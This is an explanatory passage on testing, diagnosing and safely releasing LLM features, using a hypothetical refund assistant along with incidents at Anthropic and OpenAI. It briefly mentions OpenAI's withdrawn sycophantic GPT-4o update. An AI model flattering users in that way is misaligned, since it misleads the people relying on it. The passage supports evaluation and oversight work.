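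The refund assistant could have a similar bug that loses the order record when a customer leaves to look for a receipt and returns an hour later. A test can check for this without the wait by saving a conversation, setting its last activity to two hours earlier, and then sending the next message.

The third change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it because the new Claude Opus 4.7 wrote at length, which also made it better at hard problems. The instruction passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evals. One eval showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

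The 3% figure comes from one eval among several, so InfoQ's description of it as a drop in quality is too broad. Anthropic doesn't say how many evals it ran or how uncertain the result was. Small evals often miss a drop of about this size, since the refund team would need about 1,770 conversations per version to detect a drop of three percentage points reliably. Removing the line was still a sensible precaution because it was easy to undo.

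According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analyzed 6,852 session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching before it edited to editing first, a change that pass rates might have missed. The refund team could similarly track how often its assistant looks up the delivery date before answering. A drop could be an early sign of trouble, before anyone confirms that the assistant has made a forbidden promise.

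### Why complaints didn't point to a cause

In both incidents, each fault affected only some users. Suppose 2% of refund conversations resume after a long pause, and a bug raises the share of these that get an unsatisfactory reply from 5% to 15%. That adds 200 bad conversations a day. If one in 20 bad conversations leads to a complaint, total complaints rise from about 250 a day to 260, while chance alone often moves the total by 16 or more. Complaints about resumed conversations rise from five a day to 15. The team would soon notice that increase if it counted those complaints separately, but it would only do so if it already suspected that pauses matter.

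Failures are harder to diagnose when several faults occur at once. If a team fixes one of three bugs and customers keep complaining, it may wrongly conclude that the bug it fixed wasn't a cause. The symptoms may also seem unrelated, as when Claude Code became forgetful and wrote worse code.

Sometimes there is no single large fault to find. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its coding agent, and found several small issues but no large problem that explained a steady decline. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug in fewer than 0.25% of sessions could make the agent switch languages mid-sentence. Users were also connecting more tools, and in a growing share of sessions Codex replaced the conversation with a summary to free up space. Evals showed that repeated summaries hurt performance.

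The investigation missed at least one bug. The developer John Zachary Fitch traced it to a security change in Codex releases from October 1, 2025. The change removed settings that programs use to find shared code libraries. In some users' setups, programs then used other libraries and ran far more slowly, often without an error message. Fitch reported the cause in January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. Tests on a machine that didn't need those settings would have missed the problem.

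### Regression suites

The refund team can collect important conversations and past failures in a fixed set, called a regression suite, and rerun it after each change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning the suite whenever the model, prompt, search ranking or document collection changes. It advises looking for broken requirements, such as weaker refusals, rather than different wording. Anthropic suggests moving cases from capability evals into the suite once the feature passes them reliably.

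A test suite can't require every case to pass. If the assistant passes each of 500 conversations 99% of the time, it will pass all 500 in only about 0.7% of runs, even when nothing is wrong. The team has to rerun failures and set a tolerance for each check, which takes time and lets some regressions through.

A fixed suite also covers only situations the team already knows about. *RADE* (2026) therefore recommends testing each update on a fresh set too, with a different mix of inputs. It also proposes a simple measure of how much an update changes behavior:

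D = share of test conversations in which the old and new versions choose different outcomes

For the refund assistant, the outcomes might be promising a refund, refusing one, offering an inspection or passing the customer to a person. If an update changes the outcome in 12 of 400 conversations, D is 3%, and a specialist can read all 12. Some of the changes may be improvements. The measure misses errors that leave the outcome the same, such as a refusal that quotes the wrong deadline, so the team still has to grade the replies.

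### One change at a time

If the team introduces a new model, a new prompt and a new search index on the same day, and the feature then makes twice as many forbidden promises, the team won't know which change to undo. Releasing them separately makes the cause clearer, but with a week-long test for each, the three changes take three weeks.

Testing each change separately can also miss a fault that appears only when changes are combined. Anthropic's length limit caused problems in combination with other prompt changes, and each part of OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update had looked beneficial on its own. The team should therefore also test the exact combination that customers will get.

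Feature flags, which are temporary switches that turn parts of a program on or off, make testing harder. OpenAI removed more than 60 of them during the Codex investigation. Sixty independent flags allow more than a quintillion combinations, so nobody could test them all. Removing old flags reduces that number, but it also takes away a quick way to turn a change off.

### Removing prompt lines to test them

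Ablation means removing one part of a system to see what it contributes. For a prompt, the team deletes one line, runs both versions on the same conversations, and repeats this for each line.

Testing each line of a 40-line prompt on 1,000 conversations, with four replies per conversation at 2 cents each, would cost about $3,200 before grading. The team has to repeat the work for each model it uses, because a line that helps one may harm another. If it uses a 5% significance threshold, about two of the 40 lines will seem to matter even if none does.

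Ablation also misses lines that serve the same purpose. If two lines tell the assistant to check the delivery date, removing either may change nothing, while removing both causes the assistant to make promises it is forbidden to make. After deleting several lines that seem useless, the team has to test the shortened prompt as a whole. An important line can also look useless if the evals don't cover late returns.

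Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evals on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing individual lines. It also plans to restrict changes meant for one model to that model. The length limit, written for Opus 4.7, had also affected two older models.

### Continuous evals on production systems

After the 2025 incident, Anthropic said it would run quality evals continuously on the systems that serve real users. Such evals can catch problems that appear only on those systems, and problems that start when nothing new has been released. Evidence that a feature works also goes out of date between releases, within about five weeks according to one uncertain estimate for an AI job interviewer.

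A small daily eval is noisy, though. If the refund assistant passes 90% of 50 fresh conversations, the 95% confidence interval extends about 8 percentage points either way. Combining a week's results narrows it to about 3 points, but the team may learn of a fault days late. A larger daily sample costs more.

Rare routing faults require a different test design. If 0.8% of requests go to a bad server, 50 test conversations an hour will reach it about once every two and a half hours, and one failure will look like an ordinary mistake. It's better to send enough tests to each group of servers to compare their results, as OpenAI did with each type of hardware behind Codex. Some tests still have to go through the normal router, with a record of which server answered, because tests sent directly to the servers can't detect routing errors.

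The test environment can fail too. Anthropic ran the same model on the same coding tasks with six different limits on computing resources. Under the strictest limits, 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure errors, compared with 0.5% when there were no limits. A drop in an eval score may therefore be caused by test machines running short of memory, so the team should count infrastructure errors separately.

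A cheaper check can show when a full eval is worth running. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that checking one endpoint hourly with their method costs 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for a 100-question benchmark. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through one large service returned the token probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using inputs on which two tokens are nearly tied, so that a small change to the model can change which token it returns. Either method could prompt the refund team to rerun its regression suite, but neither can detect a new policy document or a change in customers' behavior.

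During its investigation, OpenAI also moved all internal use of Codex to the setup its customers use, and Anthropic said more of its staff would use the public build of Claude Code. This makes staff more likely to run into customers' problems, but leaves fewer people trying new features before release. Even with the same setup, staff use a product differently from customers. The retailer's employees know the refund policy, so they may never think to argue with the assistant about it.

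## Tracing failures to causes and deciding what to release

When the refund team finds a forbidden promise, it has to work out which part of the assistant to change. It also has to decide whether to release the next version while some of its failures remain undiscovered.

### Results that don't point to a fix

Many teams get stuck at the first step. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap, meaning that a team has evaluation results but can't turn them into improvements. Between February and May 2025, they interviewed 19 people who build products on existing language models, at organizations ranging from startups to Fortune 500 companies. The participants described ten practices:

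| Kind of work | Practices (and how many of the 19 described them) |
|---|---|
| Running evaluations | Informal "vibe checks" (12), user feedback (17), expert review (15), automated tests (13) |
| Designing evaluations | Working out criteria (14), choosing metrics (14), turning one-off methods into reusable tools (11) |
| Organizing the work | Agreeing on what to measure (13), documenting methods (6), arguing for time and money (10) |

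Seventeen of the 19 participants had experienced the gap. Sometimes the result was too vague to act on. One tester called a chatbot "patronizing", which could have been due to the tone of the prompt, the chatbot's persona, the length of its replies or the order of its questions. In other cases the result was specific, but any of several parts could have caused it. One participant said the cause might be a combination of six things, which took a separate set of tests to sort out, and another said it was sometimes easier to start over.

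Knowing the cause of a problem wouldn't have led every team to fix it before release. One participant reported that when problems came to light late in development, colleagues released the product anyway and said they would deal with the problems later.

The researchers recruited participants through professional networks, social media and conferences, and relied on participants' own accounts of what they did. The study therefore shows that the gap exists in teams of very different sizes, but not what share of all teams have it.

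### What surveys say about testing

Larger surveys describe similar difficulties, though their samples are narrow or self-selected. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and emailed a survey to 12,878 more. They received 332 responses, 182 of them to the part about language models. About 77% of respondents found manual testing burdensome, and 66% said evals that used language models were so unreliable that it often took several attempts to tell a real problem from random variation. About 43% had trouble with their testing infrastructure, including test failures with no clear cause.

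Small companies often have even less evidence to rely on. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed companies from one startup accelerator between December 2025 and January 2026, and 27 of the 50 invited responded. Seventeen companies reported low confidence after each update that the new version was better, two reported none and seven reported high confidence. At 19 of the companies, developers did the testing as a side task.

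*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on 20 case studies and 306 survey responses collected between April and November 2025, focusing on 86 systems in production or in a pilot. It reports that 74% of these systems depend primarily on human evaluation. But only 31 respondents answered that question, and they could choose several methods, so the result shows that about 23 had people check outputs, but not that they relied mainly on people. About 16 used LLM judges and 13 used rule-based checks.

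Testing doesn't catch every failure. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 140 self-selected VentureBeat readers and panel members. Among those whose organizations test before release, 61% said that at least one AI agent or feature had passed internal tests in the past year and then failed in front of customers. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) gives a much lower figure from VentureBeat's October survey, in which 42% of those who test said failures had slipped through, and about half of those failures reached customers. Such failures are evidently common, but the gap between the two surveys is too large for either figure to be a good estimate of how common. The figures are also a poor guide to how likely any one feature is to fail, because a company with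 fifty features has more chances to see a failure than a company with one.

### Diagnosing one forbidden promise

Suppose a customer complains that a promised refund for boots never arrived. The trace shows that the boots were delivered 40 days before the request, and that the search returned both the current policy, which allows 30 days, and an expired holiday notice, which allowed 60. The search seems to be at fault for returning the expired notice, but the assistant also received the current policy.

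The team reruns the conversation 100 times from just before the promise, using the recorded order and search results. Then it replaces the search results with the current policy alone and keeps that fixed while it changes one other part at a time:

| Documents the assistant sees | Other change | Forbidden promises in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded search results | None | 40 |
| Current policy only | None | 12 |
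| Current policy only | Newer model | 11 |
| Current policy only | Order record states "delivered 40 days ago" | 10 |
| Current policy only | Prompt no longer says "look for ways to help" | 2 |
| Recorded search results | Prompt no longer says "look for ways to help" | 31 |

The expired notice causes most of the failures, since removing it cuts them from 40 to 12. With the right policy in place, the team can't distinguish the effect of the newer model or the clearer date from chance. The prompt cuts failures from 12 to 2, a drop that would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

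The last row shows why it helps to hold the policy fixed. If the team had started by editing the prompt, it would have seen a drop from 40 to 31, which could easily be due to chance, and might have concluded that the prompt was fine. The expired notice seems to lead the assistant to promise a refund, whatever instructions the prompt contains.

The 600 runs cost $12 at 2 cents each, but a specialist who spends a minute on each reply needs ten hours, which costs $300. Six parts with two options each have 64 combinations, so testing them all with 100 replies each would produce 6,400 replies and cost about $3,200 in reading time. Changing one part at a time takes only seven setups but can miss a fault that depends on two changes together.

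The team can now remove expired documents from the search index and rewrite the line in the prompt. It then has to rerun its regression evals and repeat the diagnosis on other forbidden promises. If supplying the correct policy alone prevents six out of ten of them, fixing the search is the best place to start.

People can easily blame the model for a fault in the software around it. Lu and colleagues tested agents on 94 tasks from seven companies and found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64 out of 100 in Claude Code but 53 in OpenAI's Codex. On one research task, GPT-5.2 scored zero in Claude Code because it stopped searching too soon. It did better in Codex, whose instructions encourage models to keep using tools.

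Van der Maden and colleagues recommend making this kind of diagnosis a habit. They first suggest writing down how each part of the product is most likely to fail, how the team would notice and what it could adjust. They also advise keeping a shared log of observations, asking experts why an output is wrong as well as whether it is, and changing one thing at a time. One team said keeping such records had saved it weeks. The researchers based these strategies on participants' accounts and related work, and didn't test them in an experiment.

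Kota suggests recording, for each test, its severity, the versions of the model, prompt, search system and policy, who is responsible for fixing a failure, and which changes should trigger a rerun. With that information, the refund team could see at once that the holiday notice had expired before the promise was made.

### What informal checks are good for

In a vibe check, someone tries out the product and judges the output by feel. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that this reliance on manual testing may be a necessary adaptation, though earlier researchers mostly treated it as a problem to solve. The same input can produce different outputs, users can reasonably disagree about which is better, and familiar metrics often don't match people's experience of the product. One participant called vibe checks "irreplaceable", and others used them to discover what to measure.

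Informal checks can sometimes catch problems that metrics miss. OpenAI's testers sensed that something was off about a GPT-4o update that the company later withdrew, even though its metrics looked good. But interviews can show only that people value informal checks, not that these checks find more problems than other methods. Teams may also rely on informal checks because they lack time and tools. Several interview participants were trying to make their methods more systematic, and one described theirs as "not at all scientific".

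Developers can also judge a product differently from users. One participant recalled a test in which the technical staff saw a bug, but the user was delighted and said the system had done just what they wanted.

Informal checks are likely to miss rare failures, mainly because they cover too few conversations. Someone who tries 50 typical refund requests has about a 0.5% chance of seeing a forbidden promise. An informal check is useful for noticing that replies sound evasive and deciding to measure that, but it is poor evidence that a new version is safe.

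### Setting limits for a release

The refund team has already set limits for unclear explanations and forbidden promises. For a release, it also needs a limit for worse failures, and evidence on each one:

| Failure | Limit | Evidence before release |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear explanation | 5% of conversations | A few hundred random conversations |
| Forbidden promise | 1 in 100,000 | Regression tests and deliberate searches, which can reveal a problem but can't prove that the rate is low enough |
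| Refund paid to the wrong person | None | Tests of the code that blocks any payment to an account not linked to the order |

The current assistant makes ten forbidden promises a day, but its limit is one. If the team blocked every update that exceeded the limit, it would also block updates that improved on the current version. A sensible rule is to reject any version that seems worse than the current one, and to agree on a date by which the assistant must meet the limit.

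Expected cost gives a much looser limit. Each conversation saves $1 and each forbidden promise costs $200, so the assistant could make 500 forbidden promises a day before it cost more than it saved. Few retailers would accept that, partly because the $200 may not cover lost trust or repeated legal claims. Expected cost is more useful for comparing two versions or deciding whether a safeguard is worth its price.

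Estimates of expected cost are least reliable for failures that nobody has discovered. Suppose an unknown fault occurs in one of every million conversations and costs $50,000 each time. It would happen about every ten days and cost an average of $5,000 a day, more than all the forbidden promises combined. A test of 3,000 conversations would almost certainly miss it. The team can't estimate how often such a fault occurs, but they can reduce the damage by limiting how many customers get a new version and how much money the assistant controls.

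Even with clear limits, many organizations want a person to make the final decision. In the August survey that Plumb describes, 42% of respondents whose organizations use autonomous agents expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future. Another 32% already let some low-risk changes go live on automated results alone.

### What a staged rollout can reveal

In a staged rollout, the team releases a version to a small share of customers and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. If the new version makes forbidden promises at the current rate, each stage produces the following:

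| Share of customers | Conversations a day | Forbidden promises | Time for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | One every ten days | 30 days |
| 10% | 10,000 | One a day | 3 days |
| 100% | 100,000 | Ten a day | 7 hours |

A version that would make 70 forbidden promises a week at full scale therefore has about a 50% chance of making none during a week at 1%. With a failure this rare, seeing none in the first stage is only weak evidence that the version is free of it.

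The first stage is better at limiting the damage from a much worse version. Suppose the new version made no forbidden promises in 3,000 tests. By the rule of three, its rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. That rate would lead to 100 forbidden promises and $20,000 in losses a day at full scale, but one promise and $200 in losses a day at 1% of traffic.

The team can't wait weeks for complaints, but at 1% of traffic, people can read all 1,000 of the day's conversations for about $500. Reading only the judge's flags at full scale costs the same, but it misses the failures that the judge doesn't flag. If a version makes a forbidden promise in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, there is a 95% chance that three days of conversations will include at least one, which a careful reader could find.

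At 10%, the judge flags about 100 conversations a day, which a person can read in less than two hours. Over three days, a version as good as the current one would make about three forbidden promises, one twice as bad would make about six, and one ten times as bad would make about 30. If the team saw six, it couldn't be sure the new version was worse, because the current version would make six or more in three days about 8% of the time.

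Going slowly also delays the benefits. If the new version would save an extra $2,000 a day, spending three days at 1% and three at 10% costs the retailer about $11,300. That is a reasonable price for a new model or a rewritten prompt, but probably not for a corrected spelling mistake.

### Limits, checks and human approval

Many of the teams that Pan and colleagues studied make their agents reliable by restricting them. Of 60 surveyed systems, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. One agent that investigates software outages can write reports for engineers but can't change the systems it examines. Other teams test an agent's changes in an isolated copy before applying them to the real system, or give the agent only the permissions of the person using it.

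The retailer could similarly let the assistant pay refunds of up to $100 and send larger ones to staff. That limits the loss from each payment, but it doesn't stop the assistant from promising a customer $1,500. To prevent that, the retailer could send every late return with a claimed exception to a person. These are 1% of conversations, so the retailer would give up $1,000 a day in savings. If half of the forbidden promises occur in these conversations, preventing them would save $1,000 a day, so the restriction would only break even. Those customers would also have to wait longer.

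Checks on the reply are more selective. Ordinary code can look for wording that promises a refund, compare it with the order record, and pass the conversation to staff if the customer isn't eligible. Another option is to hold back every reply that the LLM judge flags until a person approves it. The table assumes that the code catches eight of the ten daily promises but wrongly stops 0.5% of good conversations, and that a reviewer takes a minute per conversation and makes no mistakes:

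| Safeguard | Promises prevented a day | Losses avoided | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | 8 | $1,600 | $500 |
| Human approval of flagged replies | 9 | $1,800 | $500 |
| Human approval of every conversation | 10 | $2,000 | $50,000 |

The rule-based check is no longer worthwhile if it wrongly stops more than 1.6% of good conversations. Approving everything would use up half of what the assistant saves.

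Using the first two together would leave about 0.2 promises a day if they miss different ones, which is within the limit of one. But the judge would prevent only about 1.8 more promises a day, saving $360, and the extra reviewing would cost $500. The retailer has to decide whether meeting the limit is worth the extra $140 a day.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, turn this kind of choice into a general method. A team sets a reliability target and then looks for the cheapest review plan that meets it. If an agent handles a share c of cases without review and gets a share a of those right, and reviewers get a share h of the rest right, then:

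reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

If an agent handles 70% of cases alone and gets 80% of them right, and reviewers get 95% of the rest right, the whole system is right 84.5% of the time. Its average cost per case is the cost of running the agent plus the cost of a review multiplied by the share of cases that go to reviewers.

The researchers applied this to 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan. The agent stated its confidence in each answer, and the plan sent the answers it was least confident in to a clinician. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, presumably because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. A team that compared only the models' accuracy would have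 missed this difference in clinicians' workload.

Chatrath and colleagues choose the review plan on one set of cases and confirm it on another. If the plan falls short on the second set, the team can't adjust it and retest it on those cases. This works well for ordinary errors, but the refund team would need 300,000 clean cases to confirm its limit for forbidden promises. The basic method also counts all failures equally, though a team can add a separate limit for severe ones.

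The clinical results depend on an assumption about how often reviewers are right, which is worth testing because reviewers can get careless when almost everything they see is fine. The refund reviewers would see more than 100 false alarms for every forbidden promise. If they missed half of the promises, the review would cost $500 and prevent $900 of losses, so it would still save money, but much less.

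### Going back to the old version

The team needs to be able to undo a bad release quickly. Suppose the new version makes 100 forbidden promises a day. After the team notices the problem, the new version will make about 100 more if switching back takes a day, but only about one more if it takes ten minutes.

Switching back to an old model isn't always simple. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of respondents whose companies had replaced the model in a working product in the past year, 70% said it took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% said it took almost none. If the refund team has rewritten its prompt and code for a new model, restoring only the old model creates an untested combination.

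The team therefore has to save the old model, prompt, code and settings as one package, and practice switching back before the release. It also has to maintain both versions for a while. If the retailer shortens its refund deadline during that time, the old version needs the new policy too, or switching back will cause more forbidden promises. One team in Pan and colleagues' case studies keeps older models running alongside newer ones because upgrades can break its agents.

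Reversal also does not help customers who have already received a promise. The team has to find these customers in the traces, and the retailer has to decide whether to pay.
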